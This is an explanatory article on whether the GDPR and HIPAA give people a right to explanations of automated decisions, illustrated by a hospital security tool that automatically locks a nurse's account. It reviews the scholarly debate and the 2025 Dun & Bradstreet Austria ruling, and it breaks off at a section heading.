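# Do the GDPR and HIPAA require explanations of automated decisions, and what does that mean for AI security tools in healthcare?

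## The two laws, the security tools and the kinds of explanation

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the European Union's main law on personal data. The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), a 1996 United States statute, is the basis of the federal rules on the privacy and security of health information. People often say that both laws require organisations to explain what their machine-learning systems conclude, and makers of hospital security software often repeat the claim. How far this is true depends on the text of each law, what a given tool does to a person, and which meaning of "explanation" is intended.

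Suppose a nurse opens the record of a patient with the same surname, and the hospital's systems show no care relationship between them. The hospital uses an access-monitoring tool, which is software that scores staff use of patient records for signs of snooping or account theft. The tool gives the session 0.80 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is above the hospital's threshold of 0.60, so the tool locks the nurse's account and alerts the privacy office. The score is the same whether the nurse was reading about a cousin or treating an unrelated patient during a shift that nobody had entered in the schedule.

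The nurse is invented, but real workers have faced similar situations. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) describes four Uber drivers who went to court after the company's systems flagged suspected fraud and it deactivated their accounts. The drivers argued that software alone had made the decision. For three of the four, the court found that Uber had not shown meaningful human intervention.

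### Whom each law protects

The GDPR, formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), protects data subjects, the living people whom personal data is about, whatever their nationality or place of residence. It does not protect companies' own data or the data of dead people, although member states may make their own rules for the latter. The duties fall mainly on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process the data, which here is the hospital.

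Both the patient and the nurse in the example are data subjects. The patient's record describes the patient's health. The log entry, the nurse's surname and the score of 0.80 are information about the nurse, so the nurse has rights against the hospital too. This is easy to miss because discussions of hospital privacy are nearly always about patients.

HIPAA covers less than the GDPR. Hoofnagle, van der Sloot and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2019), in *The European Union general data protection regulation*, trace the difference to the 1970s, when Europe began to apply a common set of fair-information principles to all processing of personal data while the United States legislated sector by sector. HIPAA, the law for one of those sectors, protects health information about identifiable patients until fifty years after their death. It treats the nurse mainly as a member of the hospital's workforce whose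 access the hospital has to control. Its regulations exclude the employment records that a hospital holds as an employer. Any claim an American nurse has to an explanation of why the account was locked must therefore come from something other than the rights HIPAA gives patients.

### What the GDPR's articles require

Four provisions matter here, and three of them refer to the fourth, Article 22, so it is simplest to begin there. Its paragraphs, in plain words, provide as follows:

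- **22(1):** A person is entitled not to have automated processing alone, profiling included, decide something about them, if the decision has legal effects on the person or "similarly significantly affects" them. Profiling means using personal data automatically to evaluate someone, for instance their reliability or their behaviour at work.
- **22(2):** The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract between the person and the controller, if EU or national law authorises the decision and lays down suitable safeguards, or if the person has given explicit consent.
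- **22(3):** A controller that relies on the contract or on consent must provide safeguards of its own. At the least, the person can get a human being at the controller to intervene, can put their own point of view and can contest the decision.
- **22(4):** Even under those exceptions, the decision may not rest on especially sensitive data, such as data about health, unless the person has explicitly consented or the processing serves a substantial public interest under law. Safeguards must be in place in both cases.

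A solely automated decision is one that meets the description in Article 22(1). The word "solely" excludes decisions in which a person takes a meaningful part, and the requirement of a legal or similarly significant effect excludes trivial ones. *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, public guidance from Ireland's Data Protection Commission, treats the article as a restriction on controllers and says such processing is permitted only under one of the three exceptions. To defend the automatic lock, a hospital would therefore have to say either that no such decision took place or which exception covers it.

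The other three provisions, Articles 13(2)(f), 14(2)(g) and 15(1)(h), are about information and share almost the same wording. *Rights of the data subjects*, an excerpt from ANSPDCP, Romania's data protection authority, sets them out in sequence. The controller must tell the person if it makes automated decisions of the kind described in Article 22(1) and (4). It must also give, "at least in those cases, meaningful information about the logic involved", and explain the significance and envisaged consequences of the processing for the person. The phrase "at least in those cases" makes the duty definite for solely automated decisions and leaves open whether it covers any others.

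The three provisions differ in timing. Article 13 applies when the controller collects data directly from the person, and the information is due at that moment. For the nurse's name and job, that would be around the day of hiring. Article 14 applies to data the controller gets from elsewhere, such as a staffing agency, and allows a reasonable period of up to one month. Under Article 15, the person may ask for the information at any time. The hospital therefore usually owes the first two kinds of notice before any decision has been made, but the nurse can make an Article 15 request after one, such as a lockout.

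None of these provisions contains the phrase "right to explanation", meaning a person's right to be told how and why an automated decision about them was made. The nearest wording is in Recital 71. Recitals are the numbered paragraphs that come before the articles of an EU law and set out its reasons and aims. Courts use them to interpret unclear articles, but a recital cannot create an obligation by itself or override an article. Hoofnagle and colleagues remark that the GDPR's articles are vague in places and its recitals are vaguer, which tends to confuse American lawyers.

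Recital 71 lists the safeguards that should accompany automated decisions. Like Article 22(3), it includes human intervention, the chance to give one's point of view and the chance to challenge the outcome. It also includes a right that the article lacks, the right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached after such assessment". The recital uses "should" where the article uses "shall". Much of the legal dispute is about how much legal weight to give the recital's added words on explanation.

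This wording may change, because in November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, which would amend the GDPR and several other digital laws. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining Digital Omnibus*, reports that the proposal would let controllers refuse abusive access requests or charge for them, and would reduce the duty to inform under Article 13 where the relationship between the parties is clear. It would also loosen Article 22. Turki explains that, at present, if a human could have made the decision just as well, this can count against a controller who claims that automation is necessary. Under the proposal, the possibility of a human decision would not alone be enough to defeat that claim.

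The change to Article 22 may not survive. The member states dropped it from an early compromise draft, according to *The Digital Omnibus* by the digital-rights network EDRi. In Parliament, a joint committee draft of June 2026 largely kept the safeguards on automated decision-making from an earlier committee text, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). The member states settled their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. Parliament should have its own in February, Rudl (2026) writes in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, and only then can the two sides negotiate a final text. Until they finish, the articles apply as adopted in 2016.

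### How HIPAA is built

HIPAA applies to certain types of organisation. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which writes and enforces the rules, describes them in its *Summary of the HIPAA Security Rule*. The covered entities are health plans, clearinghouses that process health transactions, and healthcare providers who send health information electronically in certain standard transactions, such as insurance claims. Nearly every American hospital is a covered entity. The rules also apply to business associates, which are outside firms that handle patients' information on a covered entity's behalf. HHS notes that a 2009 statute, the HITECH Act, expanded these firms' responsibilities. A company that runs an access-monitoring service for a hospital will usually be a business associate, because the work is hard to do without patient data.

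Two sets of regulations under HIPAA matter most. The Privacy Rule governs the use and disclosure of patients' health information in every form, including paper and speech, and gives patients rights such as seeing and copying their records. The Security Rule covers only electronic protected health information (ePHI). Organisations must preserve its confidentiality (the wrong people can't see it), integrity (nobody alters or destroys it improperly) and availability (clinicians can get it when they need it). The rule's safeguards include audit controls, which record and examine activity in systems that hold ePHI.

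That requirement is one reason the nurse's session left a trace. A hospital that never examined its access logs would have trouble showing that it complied. In Europe, the GDPR requires controllers to keep personal data secure against unauthorised access. Both laws therefore give hospitals grounds for monitoring staff, but only the GDPR gives staff rights, as data subjects, over the data this monitoring produces.

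### The tools a hospital runs

Hospitals hold ePHI on thousands of connected machines, and HHS's *August 2024 OCR Cybersecurity Newsletter* (2024) names hacking, malware and ransomware as causes of the growing number of breaches. Some of the security products that hospitals buy in response use fixed rules, others use machine learning, and many combine the two.

An **intrusion detection system** flags network or computer activity that looks like an attack. It analyzes records of which machines are communicating, how much data passes between them and over what channels, and often the machines' own logs. One common method compares the traffic with patterns from known attacks. Another builds a picture of normal activity and flags departures from it, such as an infusion pump that suddenly contacts a server abroad. The alert usually names a device or a network address rather than a person. Data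 protection law can still apply because, according to the GDPR's recitals, network addresses can help to identify the people behind them. However, the effect on any individual tends to be indirect. An analyst investigates the alert and may trace the activity to a particular employee's computer.

Email and malware filters read more intimate material but mostly affect people less. An **email filter** examines a message's sender, links, attachments and often its text, then delivers, flags or quarantines it. A **malware filter** examines files and the behaviour of running programs, and can block or delete them. The worst result for a person is usually a nuisance, but it can be more serious in a hospital, where a quarantined message might be a referral or a patient's account of new symptoms. Some products also track which employees click on dangerous links.

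An **access-monitoring tool** is designed to monitor individual employees. Its main source is the audit log of the electronic record system, which shows who opened which record, when, from which computer and often which pages. The tool joins that log to staff data (job, ward, shifts, home address) and patient data (appointments, admissions, address, surname). The combined data can show privacy officers that an employee looked up a neighbour, colleague, celebrity or relative, or opened charts with no clinical reason on file. It can also point to a stolen password, for example when an account is active at an unusual hour and from an unusual place. A high score can start an investigation that ends in a warning or dismissal and, for a nurse, possibly a report to the licensing body.

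**Automated response** is an action that a security tool takes by itself, such as locking an account, ending a user's sessions, forcing a password change or cutting a device off from the network. The tool acts on the output of the other tools, following a rule that the hospital's staff have configured, which can be as simple as "lock any account whose session scores above 0.60". Hospitals use automated response for its speed, because ransomware can encrypt a file server in less time than an analyst needs to read the alert. However, a mistake takes effect before anyone has looked at it, and a nurse whose account is wrongly locked may be unable to open any patient's chart in the middle of a shift.

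In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026) insist on distinguishing a prediction, a recommendation, a decision and its execution. Products bundle these steps together, but it helps to separate them. In the nurse's case, the 0.80 is a prediction. The alert to the privacy office works as a recommendation, and a person will decide what to do about it. The lock is an executed decision. Nobody at the hospital considered this nurse before it happened, although somebody had chosen the threshold. The law may treat the alert and the lock differently.

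### Three audiences for an explanation

When a vendor advertises an "explainable" tool, it matters who receives the explanation. The nurse, the privacy officer and a government inspector would each want one, but an explanation that suits one of them would serve the others poorly.

The nurse, as the affected person, wants to know why the account locked and what would show that the lock was a mistake. These reasons must make sense to someone with no training in statistics, and they are useful mainly because they let the person act. Custers and Heijne (2022) similarly call the right of access in Article 15 essential for people who want to exercise their other rights under the GDPR. A nurse who learns that the missing care relationship was decisive can produce the shift roster instead of only protesting in general terms.

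The privacy officer or security analyst who uses the tool needs to understand its output well enough to judge it. That includes knowing what drove a particular score and how the tool tends to go wrong, for instance whether it gives too much weight to common surnames. In the master's thesis *Privacy Risks of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Healthcare*, Saaristo (2026) tested three kinds of model on 1,000 synthetic patient records and found decision trees the most directly interpretable, because a reader can follow their branching questions to the result. The other two kinds were black boxes whose outputs could be understood only with separate explanation methods. Saaristo's models dealt with patient data, not security alerts, but the reason given for wanting to understand them applies to both: errors in an opaque system are hard to detect, and their cause may be impossible to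 find.

A regulator needs records. Under the GDPR, the controller must be able to demonstrate that it complies and that its protective measures are effective. Recital 82 says it should also keep records of its processing and provide them on request. For the locked account, the file might contain the session log, the score, the threshold, the software version and a note of who reviewed the alert and when. An inspector can learn a good deal from this file about how the hospital runs its security, but the file can be complete without explaining why the session scored 0.80 rather than 0.50.

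Vendors often do not distinguish between these audiences in their material. A dashboard that ranks the factors behind each alert helps the analyst, but that does not mean it also gives the nurse what the GDPR requires or gives an American regulator anything that HIPAA requires.

### The system in general and the single decision

An explanation for any of these audiences can also describe either how the system works in general or how it reached one decision. A general explanation might be that the tool compares each opening of a record with care relationships, shifts and family names, gives the session a score, and locks the account if the score exceeds 0.60. The hospital could write this before the nurse had ever logged in, and it would be the same for every employee. An explanation of one decision might be that this session scored 0.80, mostly because the nurse and the patient share a surname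 and the schedule showed no care relationship. The hospital could write this only after the session, and it would apply only to that nurse.

A feature attribution explains a single decision by dividing the model's output among its inputs, so that the shared surname gets one portion of the score and the missing care relationship another. A counterfactual explanation states what change would have led to a different decision, for example that the account would have stayed open if the schedule had listed the nurse on the patient's ward. General explanations of a system range from a paragraph in a staff privacy notice to the full specification of a model. The GDPR's phrase "meaningful information about the logic involved" does not specify which kind of explanation it means, since "the logic involved" could be the logic of the system or the logic that led to one result.

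### The positions

Some argue that the GDPR entitles people only to a general description of the system, because it mentions explanations of individual decisions only in a recital, not in a binding article. Others argue that "meaningful information about the logic involved" amounts to a right to explanation, and a 2025 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice gave this reading considerable support.

The disagreement about HIPAA is different. Some say it regulates the handling of health information and has nothing to do with explaining a model's output. Others say a hospital can't properly examine activity in its systems with a tool whose alerts nobody understands. A related argument, common in writing about security products, is that hospitals need explainable tools under either law to prove that they comply. Some people who accept a right to an explanation still think security tools deserve special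 treatment, because a dishonest nurse could also use whatever a hospital tells honest nurses about the 0.60 threshold.

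## The case that the GDPR gives no right to have a decision explained

In a 2016 workshop paper, Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman wrote that the GDPR would in effect create a right to explanation. Journalists and public bodies made the same claim. The best-known reply came in 2017, before the regulation took effect in May 2018. In *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi argued that the GDPR gives people only a "right to be informed", meaning that they can learn that a controller makes automated decisions and how its system works in general. On this view, the nurse could find out that the hospital's tool compares surnames and schedules, but not why one session scored 0.80.

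Edwards and Veale (2017), in *Slave to the Algorithm?*, were sceptical for a different reason. They thought the legal basis for the right was weak but not hopeless, and mainly objected that explanations would do little for the people who asked for them.

### The argument from the text

The GDPR mentions a right to an explanation only in Recital 71, not among the binding safeguards of Article 22(3). Wachter and colleagues cite a 1989 judgment in which the Court of Justice confirmed that a recital cannot itself be a rule, and they see nothing unclear in Article 22(3)'s list that the recital could clarify. They also argue that, because regulators can impose heavy fines for breaches of people's rights, it would be unfair and contrary to the rule of law to fine a hospital over a duty that no article states.

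However, the list in Article 22(3) opens with the words "at least", so a controller might owe more than the three things it names. Wachter and colleagues accept that a court could one day add explanation to the list, because a person can hardly contest a decision without knowing how it was made. Edwards and Veale also point out that, for decisions that use sensitive data such as health data, Article 22(4) requires "suitable measures" without naming any, which leaves more room to use the recital to interpret the requirement. Even so, they call these shaky foundations for a right that is meant to apply across the EU.

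The drafting history also favours the sceptics. The European Commission's 2012 proposal contained no right to explanation. In 2013 a European Parliament report proposed adding one to what became Article 22, as a right to "human assessment and an explanation of the decision reached after such assessment". The Council, which represents the member states' governments, preferred to put the explanation in a recital, and the final text did so. Wachter and colleagues conclude that the legislators left it out of Article 22 on purpose.

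That seems right about Article 22. But Edwards and Veale describe the GDPR's recitals as the place where negotiators put matters too controversial to settle in the articles, so the omission may have been more a postponement than a refusal. Parliament's amendment also concerned the article on automated decisions, so its defeat is little evidence of what the separate right of access means.

Parliament's wording also puts the explanation after a human assessment of the case. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) reads Recital 71 the same way. If that is correct, even a binding version of the recital might only entitle the nurse to learn why the privacy officer kept or lifted the lock, not how the tool arrived at 0.80.

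The controller must usually provide the information required by Articles 13 and 14 before it has decided anything. Nobody can give the reasons for a decision that has not been made, so Wachter and colleagues infer that the two articles require only a general description of the system. They also reject combining these articles with the safeguards in Article 22(3), because Articles 13 and 14 refer to paragraphs 1 and 4 of Article 22 but not to paragraph 3.

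Darapaneni and colleagues, writing in October 2026, still accept this step, treating Articles 13 and 14 as concerning a system's general logic. It is not quite conclusive, since Edwards and Veale note that a controller can explain individual results in advance by letting people try out inputs. A hospital, for example, could let staff enter an imaginary session and see how it would be scored. But neither article requires this, and a hospital would have obvious reasons not to offer it.

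Article 15(1)(h) is harder for the sceptics, because a person can use the right of access after a decision as well as before it. Wachter and colleagues answer that it has the same wording as Articles 13 and 14 and should therefore mean the same thing. The phrase "envisaged consequences" refers to the future, and the German version refers to intended consequences, which suits a description of a system better than an account of a past decision. If the legislators had wanted Article 15 to cover the reasons for a particular decision, they could have used the words of Recital 71. Wachter and colleagues admit that the wording alone cannot settle the question.

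Edwards and Veale were not persuaded. People normally request access after their data has been processed, so they thought it sensible that a person could ask about a decision already made. They also noted that Recital 63, which accompanies Article 15, refers to "consequences" rather than "envisaged consequences".

The Court of Justice rejected this step in 2025, when it ruled in Dun & Bradstreet Austria that Article 15(1)(h) entitles people to an explanation of how a system used their data to reach a particular result. Wachter and colleagues had listed a broad reading of Article 15 among four ways a right to explanation might still emerge. They considered it one of the two most plausible, though still unlikely. Their point that a recital cannot create a right by itself still stands, because the Court relied on Article 15.

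### The 1995 rule and the German credit cases

Wachter and colleagues looked for further support in the 1995 Data Protection Directive, which the GDPR replaced. A directive is an EU law that member states carry out through their own statutes. Article 15 of the directive gave people a right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing, in much the same terms as the GDPR's Article 22 does now. Article 12(a) entitled them to "knowledge of the logic involved". If those words created a right to explanation, Europeans had already had one for two decades.

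In *Enslaving the Algorithm* (2018), Edwards and Veale write that even lawyers took little notice of the rule on automated decisions and that people hardly ever went to court over it. They quote the legal scholars Izak Mendoza and Lee Bygrave, who called it "rarely enforced, poorly understood and easily circumvented".

The countries that specified what "logic" meant mostly defined it in general terms. Wachter and colleagues report that controllers in France and the United Kingdom had to disclose which factors they took into account, but not the exact weight of each. German law gave people a right to ask for the main reasons behind an unfavourable automated decision and a separate right to ask about the "logical structure" of the processing. Wachter and colleagues reason that German legislators would not have needed to enact the first right if the directive's word "logic" already covered it.

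The leading German case concerned Schufa, a credit-scoring agency. In January 2014 the Federal Court of Justice held that people could learn which data had gone into their score, so that they could correct mistakes. Schufa could keep the rest as a trade secret, including the formula, weights, statistical values and comparison groups. If the same approach applied to the hospital's tool, the nurse would learn that it uses surnames and schedules, but not that the shared surname had contributed most to the score.

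The Schufa case supports this argument less than it seems to. The court found that Schufa had made no automated decision, because the score only helped a human decide, so it did not rule on how much of the "logic" a person could demand. Austria's data protection commission had suggested in 2007 that the logic could include both the criteria and their weights, subject to trade secrets in each case. That remark was also hypothetical, since the applicant had relied on a different provision. National practice leaned towards general descriptions, but nobody had properly tested whether those were enough.

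The disuse of the directive's rule is also poor evidence of what its words meant. Hoofnagle and colleagues say that few companies complied with the directive as a whole, and they blame its low fines. People may have ignored the right because nobody enforced it. People do go to court over the GDPR's version, as the Uber drivers did.

### How few decisions qualify

The GDPR has never given people a right to have every algorithm's output explained. Even after the 2025 ruling, a person can claim an explanation of an automated decision only if the decision meets the description in Article 22(1). Wachter and colleagues thought this condition would exclude most cases even if a court recognised a right to explanation.

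They were most concerned about the word "solely". Parliament had wanted the article to cover decisions based "solely or predominantly" on automated processing, but the final text has only "solely". A controller might therefore avoid the article by adding a person who does almost nothing. The German commentator Mario Martini held that the article does not cover processing that merely helps someone to decide. Bygrave read it more broadly and held that a decision formally made by a person still counts as automated if nobody actively assessed the result before adopting it. If a privacy officer confirms every account lock with one click, the locks might all fall outside the article on Martini's reading, but not on Bygrave's.

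Courts have since moved closer to Bygrave's view. The ruling for the Uber drivers depended on whether human intervention had been meaningful. In another case about Schufa, the Court of Justice held in 2023 that a credit score can itself be the automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily. The loophole is smaller than it looked in 2017, but a hospital can still stay outside Article 22 if its staff really do review alerts before anything happens.

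The decision must also have a legal or similarly significant effect. Wachter and colleagues complain that the GDPR does not say whose view of significance counts. The same loan refusal may ruin one applicant and only annoy another. Similarly, being locked out of an account for ten minutes on a quiet afternoon is very different from losing a whole shift or facing a disciplinary inquiry.

They also noted that the safeguards in Article 22(3) do not apply when a national statute authorises the decision. If the right to explanation came from those safeguards, a law allowing hospitals to lock accounts automatically could leave staff without it, unless that law provided something similar. This limit matters less now because a right that comes from Article 15 does not depend on which exception the hospital uses.

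A person may also need to know what data a system used before they can show that a particular protection applies, a problem Edwards and Veale compare to a Catch-22. Suppose the nurse is also a patient at the hospital and suspects that the tool used the nurse's own medical record. If it did, the stricter rules on health data in Article 22(4) would apply, but the nurse could not easily show that it did without already having some explanation of the score.

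Edwards and Veale disagree with Wachter and colleagues about how far this condition extends. They think Article 15(1)(h) could also cover decisions that are only partly automated, because it requires information "at least" in Article 22 cases. The phrase permits that reading, but it is a weak basis for telling a hospital that it must explain every alert.

### Whether an explanation would help

Edwards and Veale's other objections would apply even if the GDPR clearly gave a right to an explanation. The first is that an explanation may not be what people want. In the case that established the "right to be forgotten", Mario Costeja González wanted Google to stop showing a link to a page about an old debt he had repaid. He apparently had no interest in why the search engine ranked that page so highly, and an explanation of the ranking would not have helped him.

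This objection is weaker for the nurse, who could use the reasons to get the lock lifted. Edwards and Veale accept that an explanation can similarly help someone overturn a refusal of credit.

The burden on individuals is a more serious problem. A person has to know the right exists, request an explanation, understand it and act on it. Edwards and Veale argue that most people lack the time, money and expertise to do this. They compare it to online consent, where people click "agree" on terms they have not read and companies treat the click as permission. They call the similar belief that a right to an explanation protects people in practice a "transparency fallacy". An employee who has to press an employer for an explanation, perhaps during a disciplinary inquiry, is also in a weak position.

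Edwards and Veale also doubt that the explanations would be accurate. A complex model may combine its inputs in too many ways for anyone to follow, so explanation methods often build a simpler model that approximates it for cases similar to the one in question. The simpler model captures the main pattern but misses some exceptions, and people who think a result is wrong are probably more likely than average to be exceptions. For example, a security tool may flag a nurse who covers an unscheduled shift on an unfamiliar ward because the session is unusual, and an explanation based on typical sessions might mislead for the same reason. This concern is plausible, but Edwards and Veale say they had no empirical research to confirm it.

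Some inputs may have no meaning that anyone could convey. Edwards and Veale cite LinkedIn, which claimed to hold more than 100,000 variables on each user. They suggest that many of these would record behaviour, such as how long someone takes to click. A tool that relies on surnames and schedules is much easier to explain than one that relies on the rhythm of a nurse's mouse movements. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) recommends counterfactual explanations as a way round such problems, but repeats that the GDPR contains no binding right to explanation.

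Finally, an explanation given to one person can hide a harm to a group. Suppose the tool weighs shared surnames heavily, and many staff and patients come from a community where a few surnames are very common. Each nurse from that community could receive an accurate explanation of their own alert without learning that the tool flags nurses from the community far more often than their colleagues. Someone would have to examine all the alerts together to find that pattern.

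### Impact assessments and certification

For this reason Edwards and Veale would put more effort into checking systems before they affect anyone. Article 35 of the GDPR requires controllers to carry out a data protection impact assessment before any processing that is likely to pose a high risk. This includes systematic and extensive automated evaluation of people that leads to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. The wording closely resembles that of Article 22 but lacks the word "solely", so a hospital may have to assess an access-monitoring tool even if a human makes every decision. If the assessment reveals a high risk that the hospital cannot reduce, the hospital must consult the data protection authority, which can restrict or ban the processing.

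Certification under Article 42 is voluntary. Edwards and Veale suggest that certifiers could examine the software itself or the whole procedure in which people use it, and that each sector could have its own standards. A hospital standard might limit false alarms and require separate figures for different groups of staff.

They have doubts about both privacy seals and impact assessments. Privacy seals have a poor record, they argue, citing companies that held them for years under Safe Harbor, an EU–US data agreement that later collapsed. Impact assessments could turn into form-filling, and the authorities that would check them often lack money and technical staff. Neither measure would tell a particular nurse why an account had locked.

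Wachter and colleagues recommended adding a right to explanation to Article 22(3), with clear rules on the evidence a controller must supply. They also recommended letting a trusted third party examine individual decisions where trade secrets prevented disclosure to the person concerned.

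## The case that the GDPR gives such a right, and the 2025 court ruling

The lawyers who defended a right to explanation inferred it from the purpose of other GDPR rights, while accepting that no article names it. Article 22(3) lets a person contest an automated decision, but a nurse who doesn't know why a security tool locked their account has little basis for contesting it. The lawyers therefore read that right together with Article 15(1)(h), which lets a person ask for meaningful information about the logic involved, and concluded that the information must be good enough to base a challenge on. The Court of Justice of the EU accepted a very similar argument in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

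### Four arguments for the right

Goodman and Flaxman, whose 2016 paper started the debate, wrote for computer scientists and spent little time on legal argument. They read the duty to give meaningful information about the logic involved as a duty to explain decisions, and thought an explanation should at least show how a model's inputs relate to its predictions. A loan applicant could then find out which features mattered most, or whether belonging to a minority made a refusal more likely. By that standard, the hospital would have to say how much a shared surname tends to raise a score.

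In *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation* (2017), Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles argued that a right to meaningful information about the logic of a decision is a right to explanation, whatever it is called. The information must be meaningful to the data subject, who usually has no technical training. Under the functional test they proposed, it must at least enable that person to exercise their rights under the GDPR and human rights law. How much detail that takes will vary by case.

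They also attacked the distinction between explaining a system and explaining a single decision, which was central to Wachter and colleagues' case. Many trained models always give the same output for the same inputs, so anyone with a complete account of such a model and the nurse's data could work out why the session scored 0.80. This argument is correct but of limited help to the nurse, because a hospital that owed only a general description would not hand over a complete account of the model, and most nurses could not use one. The functional test is the better argument, because a description that doesn't let the nurse see what went wrong fails the test, however the hospital classifies the description.

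In *Why a Right to Legibility of Automated Decision-Making Exists* (2017), Gianclaudio Malgieri and Giovanni Comandé preferred the word "legibility", meaning that a person can both obtain information and understand it. Publishing source code isn't enough because the person can't understand it, and a vague privacy notice isn't enough because it contains too little information. They wanted controllers to make legible both how the algorithm is built and how the organisation uses it in practice. For the hospital, this means explaining the comparison of surnames and schedules, which is part of the design, and the automatic lock, which is part of the use. Malgieri and Comandé also read Article 22 broadly, so that a purely nominal human check would not take a decision outside it. On their reading, people would get fuller explanations, and would get them for more decisions.

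Margot Kaminski's *The Right to Explanation, Explained* (2019) appeared after regulators had issued guidelines, and she wrote it largely for American lawyers. Kaminski thought the argument over whether a recital is binding missed how the GDPR works. The regulation leaves regulators and companies to settle many details, so a company that wants to avoid a fine has good reason to follow the recitals and guidelines even where no court could enforce them directly. She also treated individual explanations as one part of a larger system that includes impact assessments and audits. This partly answers Edwards and Veale's complaint that a right to explanation leaves individuals to do all the work.

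The weakest point in the affirmative case is the claim that nobody can contest a decision they do not understand. The nurse could tell the privacy officer about covering an unscheduled shift, and the officer could check this without looking at the score. An explanation matters more when the affected person would otherwise guess the reason wrongly. For example, if the tool had reacted mainly to the hour of the login, a nurse who assumed that the surname was the problem would spend the whole challenge on the wrong point. People therefore need explanations to contest decisions effectively, and this more modest claim is probably enough to support the affirmative case.

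### What the regulators said in 2018

The EU's national data protection authorities, working together as the Article 29 Working Party, adopted guidelines on automated decisions in October 2017 and revised them in February 2018. The guidelines are not law, but they show what the authorities that enforce the GDPR expected controllers to provide.

The authorities told controllers to find simple ways of conveying the rationale behind a decision or the criteria used to reach it. Controllers do not necessarily have to explain their algorithms in complex detail or disclose them in full, but the information should be complete enough for the person to understand the reasons for the decision. The authorities added that complexity is no excuse for withholding this information.

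The authorities gave the example of a lender that uses credit scores to refuse loans. It should tell applicants which main characteristics it considers, where it gets the information and why the information is relevant. The sources might be the application form, how the applicant managed earlier accounts, and public records of fraud or insolvency. In an annex of good practice, the authorities recommended telling people which categories of data the system uses and why, how it builds any profile, and how the profile contributes to the decision. They wanted the likely consequences explained with "real, tangible examples", such as an insurer showing how dangerous driving could raise someone's premium.

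Both sides of the dispute could cite the guidelines. The guidelines described Article 15(1)(h) as covering the envisaged consequences of processing rather than an explanation of a particular decision, and they called for the weight of each factor only at an aggregate level, which is close to what Wachter and colleagues had said. A few lines later, the guidelines said that people can challenge a decision only if they fully understand how it was made and on what basis. A hospital following the first passage would tell the nurse that care relationships generally count for more than surnames, but not which of the two had pushed this session above 0.60. The second passage suggests that the nurse needs to know which one did.

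### A phone contract for ten euros a month

The case that reached the Court of Justice began when an Austrian mobile phone operator refused to enter into or extend a €10-a-month contract with a customer whom the judgment calls CK. The operator relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, then called Bisnode, which indicated that CK could not be counted on to pay.

CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to disclose meaningful information about the logic involved. The company went to court, arguing that because of a trade secret it did not have to tell her more than it already had. It had sent her a score and said that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". CK could not tell from this how the company had turned those data into her score, or what she might have disputed.

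In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court found that Dun & Bradstreet had breached Article 15(1)(h), at the very least by not properly justifying its refusal to say more. That decision became final, but CK still did not get an explanation. The City Council of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the decision, refused to do so. It said the company had met its obligation, although the company had provided nothing further since the ruling. CK then sued in the Administrative Court in Vienna.

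That court had to decide what exactly the company must provide, so it appointed an expert. The expert's minimum list included:

- the personal data that went into each factor, such as date of birth, address and sex;
- the mathematical formula behind the score;
- the value that CK received for each factor;
- the intervals within which different data would receive the same value.

The expert also wanted CK to be able to check the answer, which would require the company to supply a list of the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

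The information Dun & Bradstreet had sent CK, including the score, showed very good credit standing, but the refusal rested on an assessment that she could not afford €10 a month. The Vienna court reasoned that the right of access is worthless if a company can send people an account that does not match what it did. In February 2022 it referred a long list of questions to the Court of Justice, including whether CK must receive, at a minimum, the inputs, the parameters, the influence of each parameter on her rating and the reasons for the rating.

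The Court of Justice suspended the case while it decided, in the Schufa proceedings, when a credit score is itself an automated decision. It ruled on the suspended case on 27 February 2025.

### How the Court reached its answer

The Court of Justice interprets EU laws by looking at their wording, context and purpose. On wording, it compared the translations of "meaningful information". The Dutch and Portuguese versions use words for "useful", the Romanian a word for "relevant", and the Spanish and Polish words that stress importance. The English and German terms can mean both easy to understand and of some value. The Court treated these meanings as complementary, so the information has to satisfy all of them.

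The Court read "logic" just as broadly. The Czech version refers to procedure and the Polish version to principles, and the Court combined the two. Article 15(1)(h) therefore covers all relevant information about the procedure and principles by which a system uses personal data to reach a specific result. The reference to a specific result matters most for the old dispute, because the provision now covers how the system reached an actual outcome.

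The Court found support for this reading in related articles. Article 12(1) of the GDPR requires controllers to communicate with people concisely and in plain language, and the Court applied that rule to explanations of automated decisions. It also repeated an earlier statement that Articles 13, 14 and 15 form a whole where they deal with such decisions. Wachter and colleagues had argued from the articles' shared wording that Article 15 must be as general as the other two, but the Court did not draw that conclusion. It also did not explain how a notice given before any decision could meet the same standard. A hospital can probably describe the procedure when it hires the nurse and explain the result when the nurse asks about the lock.

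The Court's argument from purpose is the one Selbst and Powles had made. The Court said that, for solely automated decisions, the main purpose of Article 15(1)(h) is to let people effectively use their rights under Article 22(3) to express a view and contest the decision. Those rights would not fully achieve their purpose if people could not understand the reasons first. The Court said only that a challenge without reasons protects people less well than the law intends, not that it is impossible, so its argument avoids the weak point in the academic version.

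The Court then read Recital 71 to mean that people must have a right to an explanation of automated decisions that significantly affect them. It followed the Advocate General, the independent adviser who gives an opinion before the judges rule, and concluded that Article 15(1)(h) gives the data subject "a genuine right to an explanation". The explanation must cover how the decision-making mechanism works and the result it produced.

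So the Court used the recital only to interpret a binding article. When the judges paraphrased the recital, they left out the phrase "after such assessment", and they did not discuss the view that this phrase limits the right to decisions a human has already reconsidered. After this ruling, a hospital would find it hard to argue that it only has to explain why the privacy officer kept the lock in place.

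### What counts as an explanation

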